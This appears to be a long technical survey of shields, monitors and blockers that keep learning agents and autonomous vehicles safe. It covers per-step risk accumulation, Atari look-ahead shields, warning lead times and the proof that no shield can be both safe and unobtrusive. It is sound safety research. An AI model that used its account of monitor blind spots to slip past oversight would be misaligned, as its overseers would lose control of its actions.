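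Engineers often model sensor errors and wind with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which has no largest value, so *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that such a disturbance can't be given an absolute bound. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), most work on safe controllers nevertheless assumes a known bound, which is rarely available in practice and makes the controllers too cautious. One alternative, which *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) adopts, is to give up on certainty and estimate the probability that the system will leave the safe region within a fixed time.

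Researchers can easily conclude wrongly that a harm can be avoided for certain. A 2021 paper on control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is inside its safe region, gave a condition that was supposed to keep a system safe forever with probability one despite unbounded noise. Five other papers had used this guarantee before Clark and Fan (2023) refuted it in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is a particle that moves randomly along a line, with no control. It meets the condition for staying on the positive side but eventually crosses to the negative side.

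So and colleagues also proved that a controller in their continuous-time setting can keep the system from ever reaching the edge, with certainty, if it pushes harder as the system gets closer. For noise of constant strength, the push has to grow at least as fast as one divided by the remaining distance. If it grows only as fast as one divided by the square root of the distance, the system can still reach the edge. A real motor has a maximum force, so it can't meet this condition all the way to the edge.

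### Assuming limits on what other drivers will do

When nature doesn't limit what can happen, engineers sometimes assume a limit. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that absolute safety is impossible. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the cars around it decide to hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. They also doubt that test driving can show that a car is safe enough. By their estimate, showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

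RSS instead plans for the worst behaviour that a careful driver could reasonably expect. To avoid hitting the car in front, a following car has to keep a distance of at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers during its response time ρ if it is accelerating at the highest allowed rate a. The third is the distance it then needs to stop while braking at no less than b. The last is the stopping distance of the car in front if it brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rules assume. If the gap becomes too small, the follower has to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which obeys these rules never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

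This is the worst-case opponent again, but with limited moves, and the safe distance depends heavily on those limits. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared. If B is 8, the safe distance is 77 metres. If B is 10, it is 88 metres, so a follower that assumed 8 could be 11 metres short. With no limit on B, the distance is 133 metres, because the follower has to treat the car in front as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic and that the proof fails if a driver exceeds the limit. They want regulators to choose reasonable values.

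*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the limits can fail. Most cars can't brake harder than about 10 metres per second squared, but better tyres or brakes can change that, so any assumed maximum "might be true most of the time, but perhaps not all the time." The follower's own brakes may also be weaker than expected if they are worn, hot or wet from a puddle. Planning for the worst combination would mean driving everywhere as if on an icy hill. Koopman, Osyk and Weast also found that if the follower has the better brakes, the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving, because it compares where they come to rest.

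Koopman and colleagues warn that a "worst case" that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with strict limits, and proving safety within each set. The only remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified its current conditions, and engineers can estimate how likely that is.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes a method for setting limits on the "reasonably foreseeable" speed and braking of other road users in particular situations. Even if traffic data shows that drivers rarely exceed a limit, some may still exceed it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore guarantees a car's conduct only under stated assumptions, and someone still has to estimate the chance that those assumptions fail.

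### How small risks add up

A risk that seems negligible for one step may be large over a whole run. If the probability of catastrophe is p at every step, given that none has happened yet, the probability of surviving T steps is

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If the risk of catastrophe at each step is p = 1/10,000, the agent survives T = 10,000 steps with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million. If the risk varies from step to step, the survival probability is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Plaut and colleagues try to keep this product high.

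The same arithmetic applies to many separate runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. A fleet of cars with that risk would have about a 63% chance of at least one fatal accident in its first million hours. At their target of one in a billion, the chance would be 0.1%.

If a run has no end, any constant risk makes a catastrophe practically certain. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens for a robot on a small grid. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6, and otherwise moves to another neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Starting in some cells gives it a much better chance of surviving a given number of steps than starting in others, but in the long run the probability of survival shrinks by the same factor at each step wherever the robot started.

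An agent can escape this decline only if it has somewhere safe to go. Wu and colleagues prove this for systems that follow a fixed policy, under their assumptions about the disturbances. If such a system has any chance of staying safe forever, even 1%, there must be a set of safe states that no sequence of disturbances can make it leave. In the sticky corridor, an agent that is standing still is in such a set, which is why an agent running in cell 10 has a 75% chance of surviving forever. If gusts of wind could also push a standing agent forward, no such set would exist and the agent would eventually fall.

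An overseer who sets a safety threshold for a whole run has to divide the allowed risk among the steps. The total risk is never more than the sum of the risks at each step, so for a threshold ε and a run of T steps, Goodall and Belardinelli allow ε/T per step. For endless runs, the allowances have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays within ε, as in the series ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on. By step 20 in that series, the allowance is less than a millionth of ε, and the agent has to behave almost as if the overseer tolerated no risk.

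## How far ahead a blocker must act

The lead time for a danger is the time from when an overseer can first recognise it to when the overseer can last avert it. On the corridor's dry floor, a blocker with a map recognises the drop while the agent is in cell 1 and can wait until cell 10 to send "stop", so its lead time is nine steps. Randomness can shorten the lead time at both ends. The blocker may recognise the danger later if chance events make the future hard to predict, and it has to send "stop" earlier if the command sometimes fails.

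The overseer has to react in whatever time is left. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame, and the game ran slowly enough for the person to step in. They note that this approach rules out tasks that are inherently fast. A computer task can be slowed down, but then the agent may take too long to learn.

### Late corrections and early mistakes

A blocker can prevent some harms by acting just before they happen. Saunders and colleagues declared a strip at the bottom of the Pong screen off limits to the agent's paddle, and the overseer could keep the paddle out by moving it up just before it crossed the line. Preventing a lost point is much harder, because the overseer would have to know the game well enough to recognise the decisive mistake long before the ball got past the paddle.

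Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games and identified the ones that need little foresight, which they call "shallow." A rule is shallow if a player who breaks it could always have avoided doing so by acting differently at some point in the previous 10 frames. In Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, but the player can prevent this by holding fire as late as the last frame. In the basketball game Double Dunk, a player can avoid stepping off the court by turning back a few frames earlier. Bowling's rule against missing all the pins is not shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses.

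Harm can be preventable even when it comes long after its cause. A blocker that correctly predicted where each throw would end up could reject the bad ones, but it would have to do so long before anything on the screen looked wrong.

### Simulating the next few steps

The backward procedure would find such early mistakes, but it needs a list of states and transitions, and nobody has one for a whole Atari game. Giacobbe and Kroening had only the emulator, which can run the game forward from the current position. They used it to build a "bounded-prescience shield", which simulates what could follow each available action for a fixed number of steps, H. The shield blocks an action if every continuation breaks the safety rule within H steps. It then picks the remaining action that the agent ranks highest, or the agent's original choice if no action remains.

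Seven sets of trained agents first played without a shield, from 30 starting states per game, to test how well they obeyed the rules. An agent passed a rule only if it obeyed the rule in all 30 runs. The agents passed in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule. Of the 43 rules, there were 24 that no agent passed, including the rule against overheating the gun in Assault, which takes no skill to obey. There were only four that every agent passed. The agents had learned to score points, so they had little reason to obey a rule that barely affected the score.

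With a look-ahead of five steps, the shield made both agents tested, DQN and a later relative called IQN, obey all the shallow rules in every run without further training. Three steps were enough for the simplest rules. But DQN still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, just as it had without the shield, and IQN broke 21 in every run.

Five steps are too few for these rules because the harm can lie further ahead than the simulation reaches, as in the three-state example of Miller and colleagues. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot that looks only two squares ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid.

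The number of action sequences a shield may have to check grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18ᴴ possible sequences of H actions, or about 1.9 million for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually simulates far fewer, because it first tries the agent's own plan and searches for alternatives only if that plan breaks the rule. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. These shortcuts help when looking a few steps ahead, but searching across the hundreds of frames between a throw and a miss in Bowling would still be infeasible.

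The computation grows this fast partly because the shield searches through sequences of actions. In a ten-cell corridor with two actions, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions, but only 20 combinations of a cell and a last action. A blocker with a map can evaluate each combination once and reuse the result.

### One safe path is not enough

The Atari shield approves an action if it finds a single safe continuation. The paper's introduction describes a stricter test, in which all continuations must be safe, but the formal definition requires only one. One was enough in Giacobbe and Kroening's experiments because the games were deterministic once started, so following the safe sequence would produce exactly the result the shield had simulated.

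The same test fails with sticky actions. Suppose a running agent in cell 9 of the ten-cell corridor proposes "run". The shield allows this because a safe continuation exists, in which the agent reaches cell 10 and the next "stop" works. But "stop" fails a quarter of the time, and in cell 10 one failure is fatal. A blocker in a random environment needs a plan that covers every outcome, including what to do next if "stop" fails.

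Requiring every outcome to be safe can make matters worse. Suppose the shield approves an action only if no outcome within five steps is harmful. The agent can then run as far as cell 6, where neither action passes, because five repeats in a row would carry the agent over the edge even if the shield sent "stop" each time. If the shield then lets the agent's own choice through, as the Atari shield does, the agent keeps running until it falls.

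A shield can avoid both problems by calculating probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the lowest achievable risk from the previous section to the next h steps only. Its shield allows an action if the risk of harm within those steps is at most θ, assuming the best possible choices after that action. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe.

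The look-ahead has to be at least as long as the safety margin that the threshold requires. In the sticky corridor, with θ = 0.1% and a look-ahead of five steps, the shield allows "run" up to cell 5 and sends "stop" from cell 6, where the chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 1,024, just within the limit. With a look-ahead of three steps, it also allows "run" in cells 6 and 7, because the agent can't reach the drop from there in three steps. It first detects the danger in cell 8, where even the safest action has a 1.6% risk, sixteen times the limit.

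The look-ahead can also be too long. Catastrophe is often practically certain in an endless run, so a shield that looked infinitely far ahead could not distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the look-ahead for this reason, and because errors in the model may add up over time. An earlier paper, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), limits it to the states the agent can reach within a fixed number of turns. It also saves time by evaluating the agent's next decision while the agent is still busy with its current task.

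When there are too many outcomes to list, a blocker can simulate a random sample of them. Goodall and Belardinelli use a learned model of the game to simulate the agent's own policy many times, and switch to a backup policy if too many of the simulated futures end badly. By their bound, estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 simulations, even with a perfect model. Estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. Unlike the number of possible sequences, these numbers do not grow with the length of the look-ahead. But the method only estimates whether the agent will cause harm if left alone. It does not check whether the backup policy can still prevent that harm, which is harder to determine.

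A learned model also makes mistakes, and these build up over a long simulation. To keep the final estimate within ε over n steps, Goodall and Belardinelli require the model's error at each step to be at most ε/n. Looking ahead 50 steps therefore requires a model ten times as accurate as looking ahead five does. To avoid long simulations, they use a "safety critic", a network that learns from experience how much harm tends to follow a given situation. The shield simulates a limited number of steps and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses critics for the same purpose.

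### The cost of a safety margin

With a perfect map, we can calculate exactly how much earlier the blocker has to act because of stickiness. If the blocker first sends "stop" where r repeats in a row would carry the agent over the edge, the risk on each approach to the drop is 0.25ʳ, as we found earlier.

With a margin of ten, the agent could never leave cell 1 of the ten-cell corridor, so the table uses a corridor of 100 cells. An agent on a dry floor would earn 99 points there. The agent returns to the start after each approach. The points exclude the extra third of a point that the agent gains on average when "stop" takes effect late.

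| Margin r | First "stop" sent in | Points per approach | Risk per approach | Risk over 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 100 | 99 | 25% | practically 100% |
| 5 | cell 96 | 95 | about 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 10 | cell 91 | 90 | about 1 in a million | 0.95% |

A margin of five looks safe for a single approach but is almost certain to fail at least once over 10,000 approaches. Increasing the margin to ten brings the total risk below 1%, but the agent loses nine points per approach.

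With a margin of r cells, the total risk over N approaches is at most N × 0.25ʳ, so a margin of at least log₄(N/ε) cells keeps the risk at or below ε. If the agent makes four times as many approaches, one more cell of margin is enough to keep the same bound. The margin matters more in a shorter corridor, because nine points are about 9% of what the agent could earn in the long corridor and everything it could earn in the short one.

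The margin also depends heavily on how likely "stop" is to fail. To keep the total risk to 1% over 10,000 approaches, the margin must be 10 cells if "stop" fails 25% of the time, 20 cells if it fails 50% of the time, and 132 cells if it fails 90% of the time. A margin set for a 25% failure rate gives a total risk of 24% if the true rate is 35%.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If the control jams permanently on one approach in a thousand, no margin can bring the risk per approach below 0.1%. To reduce it further, a blocker would need a second way to stop the agent that doesn't rely on the same control.

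### Whether warnings come in time

A margin is useful only if the blocker knows where the danger is. Otherwise the blocker has to rely on a forecast, and forecasts get less accurate further ahead. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, measured this in a simulation. A robot carries a chemical between two laboratories, choosing its route partly at random, while other objects wander around the building. A monitor estimates the probability that the robot will fail within the next k steps, usually by colliding with something. It can query only one of ten short-range sensors at a time, and the sensors sometimes miss what is there.

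They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Zero is perfect, and a monitor that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. For comparison, they also scored an "oracle" that was always given the true positions of the robot and the obstacles. The oracle's score rose from 0.015 for forecasts one step ahead to 0.112 for 15 steps ahead, while the trained monitor's rose from 0.056 to 0.140.

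Better sensors would help much more with short forecasts than with long ones. At one step, the trained monitor's error was almost four times the oracle's, but at 15 steps it was only about a quarter higher. Most of the error at 15 steps came from random events that hadn't happened yet. Scores at different horizons are not perfectly comparable, because failures are rarer in a shorter window and rare events are easier to score well on. Still, even the oracle, with complete knowledge of the present, could not give a reliable long-range warning.

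A warning also has to leave enough time to act. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Stress* with a simulated one-tenth-scale model car driving through crossing traffic. The car's software plans a path that keeps a minimum distance from each other car. As a by-product, it calculates how much the plan would improve if the car could pass each one slightly more closely. A high total, which the paper calls "stress", means that a path keeping those distances is hard to find. The monitor raises an alarm when the stress crosses a threshold.

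An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which full braking could still have prevented the collision. Out of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. The stress alarm gave a timely warning in 213 of these, and a set of 15 conventional detectors, based on measures such as distance and time to collision, did so in 146. In 78 cases, a quarter of the total, neither gave a timely warning. An alarm went off in all 78, but typically 0.05 seconds after the deadline.

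In 85 cases, only the stress alarm came in time. Chahine and colleagues reran these scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of the 85 crashes. Since the simulation gives identical results unless something changes, the braking must have prevented those crashes. It is less clear how much the alarm contributed, because braking at some arbitrary moment might have prevented many of the same crashes. Chahine and colleagues have not yet run that comparison. They also allowed each system to raise false alarms in up to 10% of harmless training scenarios, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily.

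The other cars followed fixed paths at constant speeds, so random traffic did not cause the late warnings. Real drivers change speed and direction, which would make prediction harder, especially for the conventional detectors, which assume constant speeds. Even in these predictable scenes, delaying the measurements by 50 milliseconds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 578, and a delay of 100 milliseconds raised it to 969.

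A monitor's usefulness depends on what it measures as well as how quickly it responds. In six pairs of scenes, another car cut in front in exactly the same way, but the neighbouring lane was open in one scene and blocked in the other. The stress alarm went off only when the lane was blocked. It responds to the loss of escape routes, which is closer to the information a blocker needs than distance is. However, the alarm needs about a second of observation to build up, and it gave no advance warning when a car crossed an intersection at more than about 2 metres per second. Conventional detectors still gave about four seconds of warning in that case.

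### Harm that gives no warning

Monitoring can prevent a gradual harm if detecting it and reacting take less time in total than the harm takes to develop. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive this condition for software agents, such as those that trade on financial markets. In their example, a faulty trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and reaches it after 20 seconds. The monitor's readings are noisy, so detecting a fault reliably takes about 35 of them. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor detects the fault in about 3.5 seconds, and the controls take effect 0.05 seconds later. By the same formula, a reading every 0.6 seconds would be too slow, because detection would take about 21 seconds.

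They argue that monitoring can't help at all against sudden, irreversible events. Examples are a bank transfer that can't be recalled or a trade that has gone through. Their model treats these events as arriving at random, at an average rate Λ. The probability of at least one within time T is then

1 − exp(−ΛT),

where exp is the exponential function. If the rate is one per 1,000 hours, the probability over 100 hours is 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that this number stays the same however many monitors there are, however often they take readings and however strongly they can intervene. Only removing the dangerous action from the agent's reach beforehand lowers Λ.

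The conclusion depends on the explicit assumption that nothing done while the agent is running changes Λ. If no intervention can change the rate, it follows almost immediately that none can change the probability. The simulations can't test this assumption, because they generate event times independently of what the monitor does.

The assumption is false for many agents. An overseer who switches the agent off after 50 hours cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 4.9% without detecting anything. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a controller can't react in time to a sudden event, because it learns of the event only when it happens. They are right about reactions to the event itself, but an overseer can also react to something that happened earlier.

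Suppose an attacker takes control of an agent, and the rate of irreversible transfers rises to one every 10 hours. If the attack lasts 20 hours, the chance of at least one transfer is 86%. If a monitor notices the attack and shuts the agent down within an hour, the chance falls to 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee consider a rate that rises when an agent misbehaves, but they assume that no intervention can end the misbehaviour.

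A blocker can do even better, because it checks each transfer before it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limits that reject oversized trades before they reach the market, and they count these as prevention. They also count confirmation steps and settlement delays, which leave time between a decision and the moment it becomes irreversible. A blocker that holds every transfer for checking also creates this time, although it works while the agent is running. Nagaraj and Lee's argument is therefore about monitors that can only watch and react, and it is a good reason to check actions before they take effect.

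Some dangers do fit their assumption more closely. Suppose one section of the corridor floor can collapse at any moment without warning. Once the agent is standing on it, closer monitoring and faster reactions don't help. The blocker can reduce the risk only by keeping the agent off that section or limiting its time there. If the agent has to cross it to earn any points, the blocker can't make the crossing safe and has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

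## What to block when no action is certain to be safe

A blocker that accepts some risk needs a rule for deciding which actions to refuse. If the safety threshold is zero, it can use the rule from the worst-case backward procedure and refuse any action that could lead to a marked state. Heck and colleagues call a shield that follows this rule a classical shield. At a threshold of zero, even in a random environment, a classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

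A shield that allows no risk can block actions whose small risk an overseer would accept. In one of Heck and colleagues' test environments, a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, an agent without a shield fell in 12.5% of runs. An overseer who accepted a 20% risk could have left this agent alone, but the classical shield rejected 98% of its actions.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

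One obvious repair is to block any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. But in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would leave the agent with nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their δ-shield allows action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ V(s),

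where V(s) is the lowest achievable risk and risk(s, a) assumes the best possible choices after a. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action with up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man and on warehouse robots. They estimated how the ghosts and the other robots move by counting their past moves, and left the rewards out of the shield's model. Leaving out the rewards made the model at least ten billion times smaller, because every coin that could already have been collected doubles the number of states. The shielded agents caused fewer violations and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

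In the sticky corridor, however, the rule treats cell 10 just like cell 2 when the agent is running, because "run" is exactly four times as risky as "stop" in every cell. If δ is above 1/4, the shield blocks "run" in both cells. Otherwise it allows "run" in both, including the step over the edge. For an agent that is standing still, the lowest risk is zero, so any δ above zero blocks "run". The safest policy also had no risk in all four of Heck and colleagues' test environments, and there the δ-shield blocked exactly what the classical shield blocked. An additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks, avoids this particular problem.

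A deeper problem is that both versions judge each step separately. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless careful action or a hasty one that causes a catastrophe 10% of the time. The third stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Suppose the overseer accepts a 20% risk for the whole run and sets δ to 0.5. At the first stage, the hasty action has a risk of 19% if the agent is careful afterwards, and the careful action has a risk of 10%. The shield allows the hasty action because 19% is less than twice 10%. The two figures are the same at the second stage, so the shield allows the hasty action again. An agent that is hasty both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which is more than the 20% the overseer accepted.

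Here, a shield has to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions, because it can allow haste at the second stage only if the agent was careful at the first.

### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

Memory solves the three-stage example, but Heck and colleagues prove that it isn't enough in general. For every safety threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can both keep every agent within the threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged.

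In a concrete version of their example, the wind carries a drone into the left or the right street, each with 50% probability. In either street, the drone can land safely or fly on, and flying on always ends in a crash. The overseer accepts a crash probability of up to 50%. A policy that flies on in only one of the streets, whether left or right, is acceptable because it crashes half the time, but a policy that flies on in both always crashes.

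Suppose the drone is in the left street and proposes to fly on. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the safe policy that flies on only in the left street. If the shield allows this, it must block the same action in the right street, because otherwise it would let through an agent that always crashes. But then it interferes with the safe policy that flies on only in the right street.

To choose correctly, the shield would need information about what the agent would have done in the street it did not enter. A limit on probability applies to all possible runs, but the shield observes only one. A better model or a faster computer would not help, because the proof already assumes the shield has a perfect model and unlimited memory.

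Lower thresholds don't help either. If the wind brings the drone to this fork in only 2% of flights, and the rest end safely, then the total risk is 1% for flying on in one street and 2% for flying on in both. No shield can enforce a limit of 1% here without blocking some safe policy.

The conflict disappears if the tolerance is zero, because a possible crash in one street breaks the rule regardless of what happens in the other. It also disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent never makes random choices, since only one run is then possible. If the agent chose a street by tossing a coin, the conflict would return even without wind.

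### Guessing what the agent would have done

A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs it can't see. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. Each step adds

(probability of getting this far) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest risk in that state).

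The shield allows an action as long as the total added risk stays within ε − V(s₀), the safety threshold minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the three-stage example, this limit is 10 percentage points, and haste at the first stage uses 9 of them. Haste at the second stage would add another 8.1, because the agent gets that far 90% of the time. That would exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 19%.

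The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow a crash at the fork. Flying on in the left street uses all 50 available points, so the shield allows it. It allows flying on in the right street for the same reason, so an agent that always flies on always crashes. The shield guarantees only that the agent's choices so far are compatible with some safe policy. Heck and colleagues compare this to treating a suspect as innocent until proven guilty.

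Their pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the runs it can't observe, and it allows only the safest actions until the agent has been careful enough to make up for that. In the three-stage example, the most reckless policy has a risk of 27.1%, so the shield replaces a hasty first action with a careful one. After that, the total risk is 19% even with the worst behaviour, so the shield allows any action. This shield keeps every agent within the threshold, but at the fork it makes the drone land in both streets, even though the overseer would have accepted a crash in one of them.

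A shield can do better by deciding in advance where the agent may take risks. It could let the drone fly on only in the left street, only in the right street, or with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. They prove that every finite environment has at least one saturated shield, but they have no general method for computing it.

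The approximation starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices, accepting each one if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the threshold. The order of the log matters because if flying on in the left street comes first, the left street gets the whole allowance.

The shield can also grow while the agent works. It blocks a new choice the first time and may add it to the allowed choices after the episode ends. The update has to wait until then because a shield that updated mid-flight would approve flying on in whichever street the drone had entered, and the drone would crash every time.

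Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks. The table shows the results for an agent that ignores safety, in the larger of two drone-delivery tasks, with a threshold of 20%.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 96.7% |
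| Built from a log | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built while running | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The additive δ-shield looks best here, but it has no guaranteed limit on its crash rate. In the smaller drone task, with the same threshold, the same kind of agent crashed 24% of the time. In a task about saving battery power, the failure rate was 47.9%. Both rates were the same as without a shield. The shields built from a log or while running do have a proven limit, and they used most of the permitted risk in the task shown above. They helped much less with an agent that acted at random. In the smaller drone task, the log-based shield allowed 72.2% of that agent's actions, the same as the classical shield, presumably because a random agent rarely repeats the same sequence of events.

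### Making the agent declare its risks in advance

In the impossibility proof, the agent reveals its intentions one step at a time. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead make the agent say beforehand how it will divide its risk among the possible outcomes.

They add a number q to the state, which is the agent's risk allowance: the highest probability of catastrophe it may still run from that point on. It starts at the safety threshold. Whenever the agent chooses an action a, it must also name an allowance q′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. These have to satisfy two conditions:

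Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q, and q′(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every s′.

The first condition stops the agent from allowing itself more risk, on average over the next states, than it is allowed now. The second ensures that the agent can stay within the limit it sets for s′, since no policy can get the risk from there below V(s′).

At the fork, the allowances for the two streets may average at most 50%. The agent can choose 100% for the left street and 0% for the right, which lets it fly on in the left but makes it land in the right. It can also choose the reverse, or 50% for each, which lets it fly on half the time in either street. It can't always fly on in both, because the allowances would then average 100%.

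The average allowance never rises above its starting value, so it never exceeds the safety threshold. In a catastrophic state V is 1, so the allowance there must also be 1. The average allowance is therefore at least as large as the probability of catastrophe, which means that probability can't exceed the threshold either.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that a shield using the exact values of V leaves the best safe policy available to the agent. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because this shield receives information about the runs that don't happen. In practice the shield has only approximate values, which must never be below the true ones. The usual calculation starts from zero and approaches V from below, so it could let the agent make promises that no policy can keep. The researchers use a method that also approaches V from above.

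They trained agents on six tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods that learn to respect a limit by trial and error. Learning was noticeably slower in two tasks where the most direct route to the goal led into lava.

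The method requires the agent to learn to manage an allowance as well as choose actions. An overseer therefore can't simply add such a shield to a finished agent that only proposes its next action. Something else would have to set the allowances for the agent, which would again mean guessing what the agent would do elsewhere.

### How much data a probability takes

Building any of these shields requires knowing the transition probabilities. In a deterministic corridor, mapping every transition would take forty attempts in a simulator, one for each combination of cell, last action and new action.

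If "stop" works only some of the time, a single attempt shows very little. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of attempts that is always enough. After n independent attempts, the probability that the observed frequency is off by η or more is at most

2 exp(−2nη²).

For the estimate to be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 attempts, the same number as for the simulated futures in the previous section. For 95% confidence about all forty combinations at once, the blocker can allow each only a fortieth of the 5% chance of error. That raises the number to about 36,900 attempts per combination, or 1.5 million in total.

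Even this doesn't show which outcomes are possible. Suppose an action has never caused a fall in 1,000 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval still allows for a fall in up to 0.37% of cases. More attempts lower that figure, but never to zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that data alone can therefore never prove a transition impossible. This is a problem for an overseer with zero tolerance, who relies entirely on the list of possible outcomes. The usual solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability, so that enough attempts would almost certainly have revealed it.

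### Planning for the worst values that fit the data

A blocker can allow for errors in its estimates by using a range for each probability and planning for the most dangerous value in it. Suppose "stop" has failed in 25 of 100 attempts in the corridor. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate is between 11% and 39% with 95% confidence. If each approach to the drop must carry a risk of less than 0.1%, a blocker using the 25% estimate needs a margin of five cells, while one using 39% needs eight. If the frequency stayed at 25%, 10,000 attempts would reduce the margin to six cells. Reducing it to five would take about 1.3 million attempts, because a margin of five only just meets the limit even if the true rate is exactly 25%.

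Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build this caution into the risk-allowance shield. They assume access to a simulator that can try any action in any state, and they need to know either which transitions are possible or the minimum probability of each. They use the simulated attempts to compute a range for every transition probability, wide enough that all the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The conditions on the agent's allowances must hold for the worst probabilities within those ranges. If the ranges are correct, every policy the shield allows stays within the safety threshold in the real environment.

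They tested it on two versions of each of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 attempts per state and action. For comparison, they built a second shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It often earned good rewards, but with small and medium amounts of data it frequently violated the safety threshold. The robust shield stayed within the threshold but earned less at first. With more data, its rewards came close to those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. When data was very scarce, as in one version of Pac-Man, the ranges were so wide that no policy could meet the threshold in the worst case, so they could not build a robust shield. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a strict limit, so the case for the robust shield's safety rests mainly on the proof.

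### Learning the risks while taking them

Many agents have no simulator that can start in any state. Brorholt and colleagues study an agent that always begins in the same place and learns about the environment only by acting in it. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. During training, the agent records what happens, and every 1,000 episodes the software recalculates the probability ranges and builds a new shield from them.

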